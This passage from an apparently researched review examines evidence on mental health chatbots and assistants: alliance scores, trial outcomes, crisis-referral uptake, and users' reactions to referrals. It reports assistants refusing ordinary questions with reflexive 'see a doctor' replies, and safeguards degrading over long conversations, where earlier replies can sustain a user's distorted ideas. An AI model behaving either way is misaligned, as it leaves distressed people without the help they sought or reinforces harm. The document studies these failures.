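In DistressBench, clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognized the user's distress. Rein and colleagues traced this to their guidelines, which didn't specify whether a reply has to put the distress into words or can show recognition by acting on it. For example, a friend who hears that someone hasn't slept for five weeks and offers to come round has noticed the distress, but a strict marker would give her no credit unless she also said something like "you must be exhausted".

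Rubrics turn attentiveness into the kind of checklist that Noddings distrusted. DistressBench partly addresses her concern by having clinicians write different criteria for each conversation, but its data give her distrust some support. Clinicians who marked the replies also said whether they would send them. They agreed well about whether a reply named a suitable service, but hardly at all about whether it was fit to send. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those the clinician wouldn't send, so the score is only a weak indicator of a reply's overall quality.

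Elliott and colleagues' work on empathic reflections suggests that sympathetic sentences are not enough on their own. A model trained to satisfy a checklist might produce all the right sentences in every reply, whether or not the user could take them in.

Real conversations would be a better guide, but outside researchers rarely see them. One company that makes a mental health chatbot found that its product did better than a leading general-purpose model on four published sets of test prompts, then audited more than 20,000 of its own users' conversations. But the company was assessing itself, and its users had chosen a product with layered safeguards against suicide and self-harm, so the audit is weak evidence about people who confide in ChatGPT. Transluce had indirect information about users of general-purpose assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent it anonymized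 patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic, but they did not share the conversations themselves.

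## Whether people form an alliance with an assistant and get better

Simulated users can't show how a reply affects a real person, so researchers have to ask people whether they felt they were working with the chatbot towards a goal, and whether their symptoms changed. Most researchers who have done this studied therapy chatbots, which companies and universities build for treatment. There is much less evidence about assistants such as ChatGPT, although far more people confide in them.

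### Alliance scores for chatbots and for people

Several teams have given chatbot users the Working Alliance Inventory, the standard questionnaire about goals, tasks and the bond. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) compares its own scores for Pat, a parenting chatbot, with earlier scores for two therapy chatbots and human therapists. The score for Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, comes from *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025).

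| Who or what people rated | Mean score, from 1 to 5 | Who gave the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 3.36 | Users of the app |
| Therabot | 3.59 | Adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder |
| Wysa | 3.75 | Users of the app |
| Human therapists | about 3.8 | Psychotherapy patients |
| Pat | 4.10 | Parents on a training course |

On these averages, Wysa scores about the same as human therapists and Pat scores higher. But the 88 parents who used Pat, in Argentina and Paraguay, also met online in a group led by a human therapist, who assigned lessons with Pat and discussed them at the next meeting. Mostovoy and colleagues accept that the therapist may have raised Pat's score. A parent who wants a child to stop hitting his sister also has an unusually clear goal to agree on. At week 8, parents rated agreement on goals highest, at 4.19, and their bond with Pat lowest,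 at 3.92.

Averages also don't show how much users disagree. The standard deviation of Therabot's scores was 1.27, twice that of Pat's. If Therabot's scores followed a bell curve, nearly a third of its users rated it below the midpoint of the scale.

### Why equal scores may not mean the same thing

The alliance questionnaire was written to describe a relationship between two people. When a patient agrees that she and her therapist respect each other, she is describing something both of them do. Researchers who study chatbots mostly just replace the therapist's name with the chatbot's. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, asked users of a therapy chatbot called Ash to rate the statement "I believe Ash understands what I am trying to accomplish." A user who agrees because Ash's suggestions suit her goal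 would get the same score as one who agrees because she thinks something in the app understands her.

People can report an alliance even with something that holds no conversation. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues describe a study that compared people's ratings of their alliance with a chatbot and with a self-help book. The chatbot scored 0.83 standard deviations higher. Other researchers have measured alliance with a meditation app. A middling score may therefore mean little more than that someone found a thing useful and thought it was helping with the right problem.

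The people who answer the questionnaire are also self-selected. Someone who finds a chatbot useless can delete it the same evening and never see the questionnaire. A patient who dislikes her therapist may keep going for weeks, because she has appointments or finds it awkward to leave, so her low score is more likely to be recorded. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) covers 527 users of the chatbot Clare, all of whom had sought it out themselves. They were highly distressed and reported an alliance early on.

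People who rate an alliance early have little experience of the relationship to go on. In one Woebot trial, users scored the bond between 3.6 and 3.8 after three days and 3.9 after two weeks, so nearly all of it formed in the first three days. A patient who has seen a therapist for two months has probably felt misunderstood at some point and learned how the therapist responds. If she also scores the bond at 3.9, her score reflects that experience, whereas the chatbot user's may reflect a good first impression.

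### Therabot

Heinz and colleagues ran the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot that uses a language model. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Users sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it, the equivalent of roughly eight therapy sessions, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

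*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal from The Mental Elf, reports changes in scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 points among users and 4.2 points among those on the waiting list. Clinicians usually treat a fall of five points as meaningful. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more among Therabot users.

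Dartmouth announced a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure doesn't account for the improvement in the waiting-list group, which was more than half as large without the app. The difference between the groups at eight weeks was 3.7 points, and some of that may come from expectation, since people who get the app they signed up for have reason to feel hopeful and people told to wait may feel let down. About a quarter of participants were also receiving other treatment.

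Therabot showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line if it detected suicidal thoughts, and staff read its replies after it had sent them. Over eight weeks with 106 users, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and an unsupervised one might do worse. Heinz, a psychiatrist, said when the results came out that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such systems can endanger people in crisis if no clinician oversees them.

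Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, was surprised that people "almost treat the software like a friend". They often started conversations themselves, and they used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. But the trial can't show that this bond made anyone better, because the people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate. Therabot's users may have improved because they felt accompanied, because its exercises worked, or because they had a daily check-in.

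Therabot's results are better than most. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and finds an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. This means the typical chatbot user ends up less depressed than about two-thirds of the comparison group. The benefit varied a good deal between studies. Eight studies of anxiety, with 1,161 participants, showed no benefit.

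### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

Therabot's makers say that more than 100,000 hours of human work went into it. If such work helps people, an assistant not designed for therapy should do worse. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds directly. The researchers randomly assigned 185 English-speaking adults to three groups, and analysed the 147 who completed the first questionnaire. One group had nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a chatbot that helps people define a problem and find a small step towards solving it. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in questionnaires.

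Depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with questionnaires alone. Both differences are probably real, but they are smaller than 3.3 points, which Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Neither chatbot had a reliable effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

The two chatbots did about equally well, but the trial was too small to show that they are equivalent. Its results are compatible with either being better by more than two points, nearly as much as the whole benefit. Over a third of participants never completed the final questionnaire. Everyone knew which group they were in, and most had a favourable view of AI from the start. Kuta and colleagues also did not plan the comparison between ChatGPT and questionnaires in advance, so it needs repeating.

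This trial is still some of the most relevant evidence about assistants because it tested ChatGPT, which people actually use, though in a version from the winter of 2024–25. The users had no therapist, and nobody else read ChatGPT's replies. Kuta and colleagues didn't measure alliance, so the trial can't show whether the people who improved felt any bond with ChatGPT.

### Woebot with a script and without one

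A trial by the company Woebot Health comes closest to testing whether a reply has to fit the individual user. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, gave 160 adults one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks. One chose its replies by fixed rules. In the other, a language model wrote replies to what the user had typed, and software checked them before the user saw them. Both versions asked how the user was feeling and why, checked that they had understood the user, and offered the same exercises.

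The version of Woebot with the language model was much better at understanding users than the rule-based version. When Woebot described a user's problem back to them, users confirmed that it was right 98% of the time with the language model and 69% of the time with the rules. Yet after two weeks both groups scored the bond at 3.9 and were about equally satisfied.

Users may not have known which version they had. When asked to guess, 66% of the language-model group were right, compared with 34% of the other group. These figures would result if about two-thirds of each group assumed they had the more advanced version.

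Surprisingly, being misunderstood nearly a third of the time did little damage to the bond. Elliott and colleagues found something similar in human therapy, where impressions of empathy predicted outcome better than the therapist's accuracy did. Woebot's checks may also have helped, since they let users correct it. The trial was too small and short to rule out a modest difference, and the company paid for it and employed all of its authors.

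The language model could still produce misjudged replies. When one user said only that they felt "hungover", Woebot replied that this can mean having had a good time and made memories. That would be painful to read for someone who had been drinking alone.

The result doesn't support the scripted referral, even though one version of Woebot followed a script. That version still asked questions, responded to the answers and kept the conversation going, which a scripted referral doesn't do. The trial also didn't compare the two approaches in a crisis. When a classifier detected a clear intention to do harm, both versions offered a list of helplines, and the user's words never reached the language model. Campellone and colleagues didn't measure symptoms, so nobody knows whether being understood more often improved them.

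### People at risk of suicide

Most of these studies excluded people at high risk of suicide, to whom this question matters most. Therabot's registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, excludes people who are in treatment for active suicidality or who have bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. Hull and colleagues excluded people whose suicidal thoughts or behaviour called for immediate referral. Kuta and colleagues didn't list suicide risk as an exclusion criterion, but they excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, which would have removed many people at risk.

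The next trials may have the same gap. A registered study of 204 people, Veeva's *Therapy and tech study*, will test adding an assistant such as ChatGPT to ordinary therapy. It excludes anyone who has ever been hospitalized for suicidality.

Researchers have good reason to be careful, since a trial might put someone in danger. But their caution means we can't tell whether the evidence applies to the bereaved woman who wrote at ten past four until she says whether she has a plan to end her life. If she is exhausted and grieving, the trials suggest that a few weeks of conversation might lift her mood a little, but they provide almost no evidence about people who have such a plan.

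Screening participants doesn't keep signs of danger out of the conversations, either. Campellone and colleagues excluded people they knew to be at high risk, but within two weeks Woebot's classifier had flagged something worrying from 30 of the 159 participants. Some of these were probably false alarms. Ash's safety system flagged 76 sessions, about 1% of the total, and a clinician confirmed that each of those users had received details of a crisis line or emergency service. Neither study tracked whether anyone used such services.

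### Feeling heard by a single reply

Claims that AI is more empathic than people rest mostly on a different kind of study, in which raters compare single replies. Quartz describes a 2023 experiment in which John Ayers and colleagues compared 195 answers by doctors on a Reddit medical forum with answers from ChatGPT. Health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time.

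ChatGPT's answers were also four times as long, with a median of 211 words to the doctors' 52. The doctors were volunteering on a forum between other duties, so the comparison shows more about how hurried people write than about how doctors behave with their own patients. In a similar test of couple therapy, published in *PLOS Mental Health* in 2025, 13 therapists and ChatGPT answered the same written scenarios. The 830 raters could not reliably tell which answers were ChatGPT's, and they scored ChatGPT's answers higher for warmth and connection.

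All these raters were onlookers who hadn't asked the question and had nothing at stake in the answer. Their opinions are still some evidence, since observers' ratings of a therapist's empathy predict how well clients do. But those observers rated a therapist working with a client who could object. Someone who reads one reply can't see whether the writer would notice having misjudged the person, or how the writer would respond.

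Rating single replies also favours what language models do well. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models readily displayed empathy but did worse than people at interpreting and exploring a user's experience. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, and current ones may ask better questions, but raters who see only a warm paragraph can't give them credit for that.

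*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* found that people rate a reply lower when they believe AI helped to write it. Blind tests, in which raters don't know who wrote each reply, therefore overstate how supportive an assistant's reply would seem to a user who knows it came from an AI.

Knowing that the listener is a chatbot may reduce the benefit less than it reduces the rating, though. Cuadra and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which people talked about something emotional, and the effects were the same whether they believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Perhaps much of the relief comes from putting the trouble into words. The bereaved woman already knows she is "telling a computer this", so any comfort she gets will come despite that. Therabot's users also reported a bond although they knew it was software.

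### Whether the bond explains the improvement

Researchers can only tell whether a bond with a chatbot helps people get better if they measure both the bond and the symptoms, and most haven't. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, 12 of which reported nothing about alliance. One of the other two was Therabot's trial. The second, with 148 Chinese students, compared a therapy chatbot called XiaoE with an e-book and a generic chatbot. XiaoE's users had the stronger alliance and the larger fall in depression. The bond may have helped, but XiaoE also taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which could have produced both results.

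Hull and colleagues report that users' alliance with Ash, an AI assistant, was comparable to that in traditional care and predicted who improved. They measured alliance after two weeks, when some users may have thought well of Ash because they already felt better. Research on human therapists has the same problem, but this study had no comparison group to help address it. Hull and colleagues reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305, including only people who answered at least one more questionnaire. They classed nearly half of the 305 as non-responders. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

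A better method is to follow the same users over time, as Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues did with therapy patients. Goldberg and colleagues (2024) followed users of a meditation app and found that alliance and distress each predicted later changes in the other, much as in human therapy. But a meditation app doesn't reply to its users, so the alliance they reported can't have come from feeling that it had understood something they told it.

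There is even less evidence for assistants. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 people in Belgium who had used AI chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support. The survey used a different alliance questionnaire, with six statements scored from 1 to 7. Members of the public averaged about 4.9 per statement and psychology students about 4.4, both slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4.

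People who reported a stronger alliance also used the chatbot more often, with a correlation of .26 among the public and .36 among the students. Alliance was also related to longer conversations among the students but not the public. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited members of the public through LinkedIn, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. They didn't ask respondents who used several chatbots which one their answers were about.

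The survey also does not show whether a bond brought people back or regular use created one. Frequent use does not mean that people got better, and could be a sign of growing dependence. The survey did not measure symptoms, though 80% of the public sample called the conversations helpful. Only about half of the students found them helpful, and fewer than one in five would recommend them.

Many respondents also had a human therapist, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement to the assistant. Among respondents from the public, 42% were in treatment at the time, and nearly two-thirds of those hadn't told their therapist they used the chatbot. A therapist who doesn't know about the chatbot can't ask what the client gets from it or notice if its advice conflicts with the treatment.

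People report a bond with chatbots, often quickly, and several weeks of use tends to reduce symptoms of depression in adults who are not in a suicidal crisis. No trial has shown that the bond causes the improvement. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, likewise write that little is known about which therapeutic processes help chatbot users get better. Building on Woebot's trial, researchers could test this by giving people the same exercises from a warm chatbot and a plain one, for months rather than two weeks, and measuring both their symptoms and the bond. If both groups recovered equally, warmth would matter mainly for keeping people in the conversation, and its value would depend on what the assistant did during that time.

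## Whether people act on a crisis referral

If someone in crisis keeps talking to an assistant, it may help her most by connecting her with a person who can help. Assistants usually try to do this by naming a crisis line once they recognize danger. But the number is useful only if she contacts the service and the service helps her. Regulators mostly check whether the assistant gave the number. California's yearly reports, for example, will count the referrals companies issue but not the calls that follow.

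Many social media platforms also automatically show crisis hotlines to users who search for or post about suicide. But little research has examined whether young people use them, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*. Researchers know more about what happens to people who do reach a hotline.

### What helplines do for people who reach them

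*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of help that suicidal adults can get without a doctor's referral or a long wait. Nine studies covered telephone lines and seven covered help by text, mostly chats with a counsellor. In the studies that measured callers' distress, it fell during the call, and chats with counsellors had similar results.

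Coders rated the beginning and end of 647 calls to the US Veterans Crisis Line and found that distress and suicidal thoughts had eased by the end. In a survey of 13,130 people who used the chat service of the national line now called 988, about two-thirds of the suicidal users found the chat helpful, and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end. The line's staff also phone some suicidal callers again in the following days. Of 550 people who received these follow-up calls, about 79% believed the calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

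These studies agree, but most have weak designs. They usually compare the same callers before and after a conversation, with no comparison group of people who didn't call. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Callers who hang up in frustration are also unlikely to fill in the closing survey. We should take it seriously when someone believes a call saved her life, but she can't know what she would have done without it. The studies also mostly measured short-term distress and suicidal thoughts, not deaths.

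Spahn and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality, and they call for randomized trials where feasible. Researchers can compare ways of answering suicidal callers, though they could not ethically leave callers unanswered at random. In a study of 1,507 calls to the US line, callers whose counsellor had received a particular suicide-intervention training felt less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call. On the Dutch line, chat counsellors trained to draw out a person's own reasons for change did no better than their colleagues.

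Kaveladze and colleagues suggest peer-support groups for people who dislike helplines, but there is reason to choose these groups carefully. The Dutch line once ran a moderated forum where suicidal people could write to one another. Of 106 users surveyed, 35% felt better after using it, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse.

Helplines also make referrals, and callers often don't follow those either. When researchers interviewed 376 callers to the US line, 44% of those whom counsellors had referred to mental health care had used it. The others gave reasons including cost, a lack of available services and their own attitudes to treatment. These referrals came from trained people who had just talked the callers through a crisis, so a developer should not expect much from displaying a helpline number.

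Most Americans in crisis don't contact 988, the crisis line that American assistants recommend most prominently. According to *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 8.9% of adults reported a mental health crisis in the past year, and 72.6% of those sought help. Among those who sought help, 17.5% contacted 988, or about one in eight of all the people in crisis, while 53.2% went to a health care provider and 39.8% to family or friends.

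### Koko asks users why they won't call

The best-known trial of crisis referrals took place on Koko, an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see those situations differently. The average user was 18, according to a separate survey. Software screened each post for signs of a crisis, and human moderators judged the uncertain cases. The software caught 64% of crisis posts in tests, so about a third of people in danger might never have seen a referral.

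*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports on 1,580 users whose posts Koko flagged in 2017. Koko had randomly assigned all users to one of two groups when they joined. Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 in the control group then went back to using the app.

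The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to try those services, and told them to be honest. Of those who later answered a follow-up survey, only 21.8% had said "very likely". The rest received a barrier reduction intervention, a short message that asks why someone would not use a crisis service and answers that reason. Users chose from a menu and could pick more than one reason:

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share who chose it |
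|---|---|
| They only wanted someone to chat to | 53.1% |
| They feared a visit from the police | 42.5% |
| Their thoughts felt too intense to share | 30.7% |
| They distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| They had no phone | 13.7% |

Each choice led to two or three sentences of reassurance. For example, someone who feared the police read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The menu left out one common reason, that the person wasn't really in danger and could manage alone. A menu can't ask follow-up questions as a person could, so Jaroszewski and colleagues had no way to know whether a user who said this was wrong. They also worried that contradicting her would make her feel dismissed.

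About eleven hours after seeing the list, users answered a message asking whether they had tried any of the services. In the group offered the extra help, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. The difference is 9.1 percentage points, and the widely quoted figure of 23% more use is the relative increase.

But only 41% of the flagged users replied. If everyone who didn't reply had used no crisis service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. On that assumption, Koko would have to offer the intervention to about 23 people for one more to use a crisis service, compared with 11 if the people who replied were typical. Users at high risk were slightly less likely to reply, though that difference could be due to chance.

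The answers are also doubtful. Nobody checked them against a helpline's records, and "tried" could mean that someone tapped a link and closed the page. Among users who had told Koko they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who replied said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues think some of these users had been hiding their distress. Some may instead have answered carelessly or given the answer they thought was expected. Morris, one of the researchers, co-founded Koko.

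As a rough calculation, suppose 100 people in crisis write posts and Koko's software detects 64 of them. If between 16% and 40% of those contact a service, as in the control group, 10 to 25 people do so. If 45% of them feel less suicidal afterwards, as on the US chat line, the referral has helped about 5 to 11 of the original 100. Koko's extra messages would help one to three more. These figures come from different groups of people, so the total is only an illustration, but the largest loss is of people who see the referral and don't use it.

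### The Dutch helpline tests a tailored message

113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month, and 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) adapted Koko's approach to see whether it would persuade more people to do so.

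The participants were 1,222 visitors aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not already said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Each chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. A random half then read a message written for that reason, with a few friendly lines of advice, a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. The other half read the helpline's usual general advice. Both groups then saw one button to leave and another to reach the helpline.

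Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read a tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general text. This difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about four percentage points with the tailored message to a fall of about nine. A gain as large as Koko's nine points is therefore unlikely.

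The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later. Both groups started at about 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who read the tailored message rose to 2.78, compared with 2.55 in the other group. Van der Burgt and colleagues find this encouraging, but the helpline is anonymous, so they couldn't find out whether anyone called. People often intend to seek help and don't, so a slightly higher rating straight after a friendly message is weak evidence that they will call.

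The most common reason people gave was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which more than a quarter of those who finished chose. Their average score on the self-test was about 33 out of 50, where 21 already counts as severe. The bereaved woman, who apologized for writing, might well choose the same reason. An assistant that takes her at her word would let her go, and one that simply tells her she is wrong might sound as if it hadn't listened.

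### Why a matched message is not a conversation

Fitting a referral to the individual seemed to make people more likely to use it in Koko's trial but not in the Dutch trial, though the two trials made different comparisons. Koko's control group saw only a list of services, while the other group had to say how likely they were to use it and then, in most cases, consider what was stopping them. In the Dutch trial, both groups named their reason, and only the message that followed differed. Being asked what was stopping them may therefore have influenced people more than the message they got in response.

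Koko's data fit this explanation. Which reason users explored and how many they read about made no apparent difference, though the trial was too small to be sure. Jaroszewski and colleagues also accept that just asking people how likely they were to use a service may have prompted some to use it. A trial could test this by asking everyone the question but replying to only half of them.

The Dutch trial also suggests that page layout may matter. More than a third of the control group clicked through to the helpline after reading ordinary advice, and the share would still be 24% even if nobody who dropped out did so. On the regular website, it was under 10%. People who volunteer for a study may be more willing to click, and the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a page that ends with a plain choice between leaving and talking to someone may work better than a link further down.

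Neither trial tested individualized engagement. Everyone who chose the same one of five reasons got the same message. Suppose the bereaved woman picked "I'm scared to talk about my feelings" because she was afraid of crying so loudly that she would wake a neighbour. She would read that many callers feel the same, whereas a listener who asked why she was scared could suggest a text service. She can't correct a fixed message, so in Tronto's terms it shows some attentiveness but no responsiveness. The trials are evidence against the idea that a little personalization will get people to a helpline, but they don't show what a good conversation would do.

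Repeating the message doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024), Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues sent short phone surveys six times a day for two weeks to 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts. When someone reported more than minimal intent to end their life, the automated tool, ResourceBot, offered crisis services, asked what was stopping them from using them, and responded to the reason they gave. It could appear at most once a day.

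People used ResourceBot 192 times. In the 165 follow-up surveys completed about an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. The participants' daily surveys recorded only three uses of such help, one of them group therapy. The study had no comparison group, and an hour is not long to decide whether to call a stranger. But the most common reason people gave for not using a crisis service, in 46% of the follow-ups, was that they didn't think it would help.

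Before ResourceBot's study began, 25 of the 74 participants had called a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. This is hard to reconcile with the studies in which most callers felt better, but differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. Surveys at the end of a call miss people who hang up, and ResourceBot's study recruited people who were still suicidal, so it would have missed many whom a helpline had helped to recover. An assistant is likely to talk to both people who were helped by a helpline and people who weren't, and it can't tell them apart unless it asks whether they have called before and how it went.

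People using ResourceBot chose to see text services 81 times and telephone lines 19 times. An assistant that gives only a phone number may therefore put off someone who is already typing to it.

### What people did after talking to an assistant

Koko, the Dutch self-test and ResourceBot all relied on menus and prepared text. Evidence about AI assistants comes mostly from users' own accounts. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 adults who had turned to AI in a crisis, and none reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the assistant kept recommending one. One person wrote that they got frustrated "because it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to sleep.

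Yet 60% of respondents took some other constructive step after the conversation: 22% used a coping technique the assistant had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One of them was desperate at the start, calmed down enough to get through the night, and called their regular therapist in the morning. If success were measured only by helpline calls, that conversation would count as a failure. Another 16% went to sleep, which may have been the safest thing some of them could do that night.

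The 60% can't be treated as a success rate for assistants, because there was no comparison group and some of these people might have called a friend or therapist anyway. They were also far from a typical group of people in crisis. The researchers found them through a mental health charity and asked for their most memorable use of AI in a crisis, and nearly four in five were satisfied with that conversation. The survey may have missed people who saw a helpline number, closed the chat and rang it, since they might not think of that as a story about AI. People who came to serious harm are also less likely to answer a survey.

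Only four of the 53 people had been actively suicidal when they turned to the assistant. More had come after a conflict with someone close to them, and over half had never tried a helpline at all. The absence of helpline calls may be partly because some people didn't think a suicide line was meant for them. The researchers didn't collect transcripts, so nobody can check how often the assistants gave a helpline number or what else they said.

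Ajmani and colleagues conclude that assistants should hold "bridge conversations", which prepare someone to approach another person. Instead of only giving a phone number, the assistant would help the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. This is close to supported referral. One of the mental health experts they interviewed had designed an online quiz for people who weren't yet ready to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. Each question taught them something about testing, and the result directed them to a clinic. The comparison is limited because a person deciding whether to visit a clinic next week has more time than someone in a suicidal crisis. Ajmani and colleagues accept that a bridge conversation may be wrong when danger is immediate.

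### How a referral feels to the person who gets one

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines why referrals from assistants so often annoy people. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. They focused on refusals, which they defined as any reply in which a model declines to engage in the way the user expects, including by changing the subject. Many refusals end by telling the user to seek professional help.

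One user told an assistant that a single drink made him more tired than it did when he was young. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. A disabled woman described suggestions to take a walk outside as worse than useless. She also avoided 988 because she feared a call might bring the police and the line had once checked her location. Telling her to call again would not address either concern.

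Users also disagreed about gentle refusals, in which the assistant changes the subject without saying so. The same woman thought these might be kinder to newcomers, but she had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. A developer who softens a referral until it blends into the conversation may therefore lose regular users' trust.

People can come to value a referral they first resented. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and he felt he was losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so the advice was easier for him to follow than for someone with no service nearby.

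The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, because they didn't trust a model to handle a crisis. But one said that giving only a phone number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them", and another thought a hopeless person would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. Clients are often furious with therapists who must call for emergency help against their wishes. The therapist can try to repair the relationship over the following weeks, but an assistant can't do this if it stops responding after the referral.

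Some of their suggestions would be easy to try. A professional proposed asking people which of two crisis services they would rather use, since even a small choice reminds them that they have some control. Another thought the assistant could ask later whom they had called and, if they had called nobody, encourage them to call then. Asking once might help, but someone who has already explained why they can't call could easily hear repeated questions as nagging.

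These interviews show how a referral can fail, but not how often. Tang and colleagues drew their example scenarios mainly from news stories and online posts, where people are more likely to complain than to report that a referral worked. The participants chose to take part, all lived in the United States, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

### How strong the evidence for referrals is

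Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, writes in *Chatbot Safety* (2026) that showing a crisis line is the accepted "safe response" to a user at risk. But he says there are "little data to suggest this is an effective intervention", and calls Koko's trial the only study of whether people follow these referrals. The Dutch trial and ResourceBot also studied this. Including them makes the evidence look weaker, since neither showed that an automated message got more people to a crisis service.

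Insel wants chatbots to do more than point people to human help, for instance by connecting a user directly to a crisis service or to someone who can book her an appointment. This would remove some practical obstacles, such as having to find the right service and explain everything twice. It would do less for someone who thinks help is useless or only wants to chat, the most common objections in ResourceBot's study and Koko's trial. She may need to talk through her reluctance before being connected to anyone, however easy the connection is.

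A developer could test this with adult users who agree in advance to be randomly assigned one of two responses in a crisis. One group would get a helpline banner with a brief reply, and the other the same banner with supported referral. Both groups would need the same emergency safeguards. The developer could give each group its own link to the same crisis service, which could then count contacts from each group without identifying anyone. That would avoid relying on what people remember or are willing to admit. The developer would also have to ask participants about other help, because someone who confides in her sister won't appear in the helpline's records.

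## What long conversations do to people in distress

Someone who gets supported referral may be ready to contact another person within ten minutes, or may come back every night for months without ever being ready. Most tests of assistants cover only a few messages, so they miss what happens over those months. DistressBench includes long conversations, but the testers in them were trying to cause failures.

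### How a conversation goes wrong over time

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long conversation with ChatGPT (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might write something its safeguards are meant to prevent.

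This is probably partly because a model works from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. At the start, its behavior depends mostly on the developer's training and instructions. Several hundred messages later, the model also has a long example of how this conversation goes, and it tends to continue in the same way. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) cites research on the chat logs of people who had delusional episodes. That research found that the chatbots' earlier replies strongly influenced their later ones, so a distorted idea could persist after the user had stopped contributing to it.

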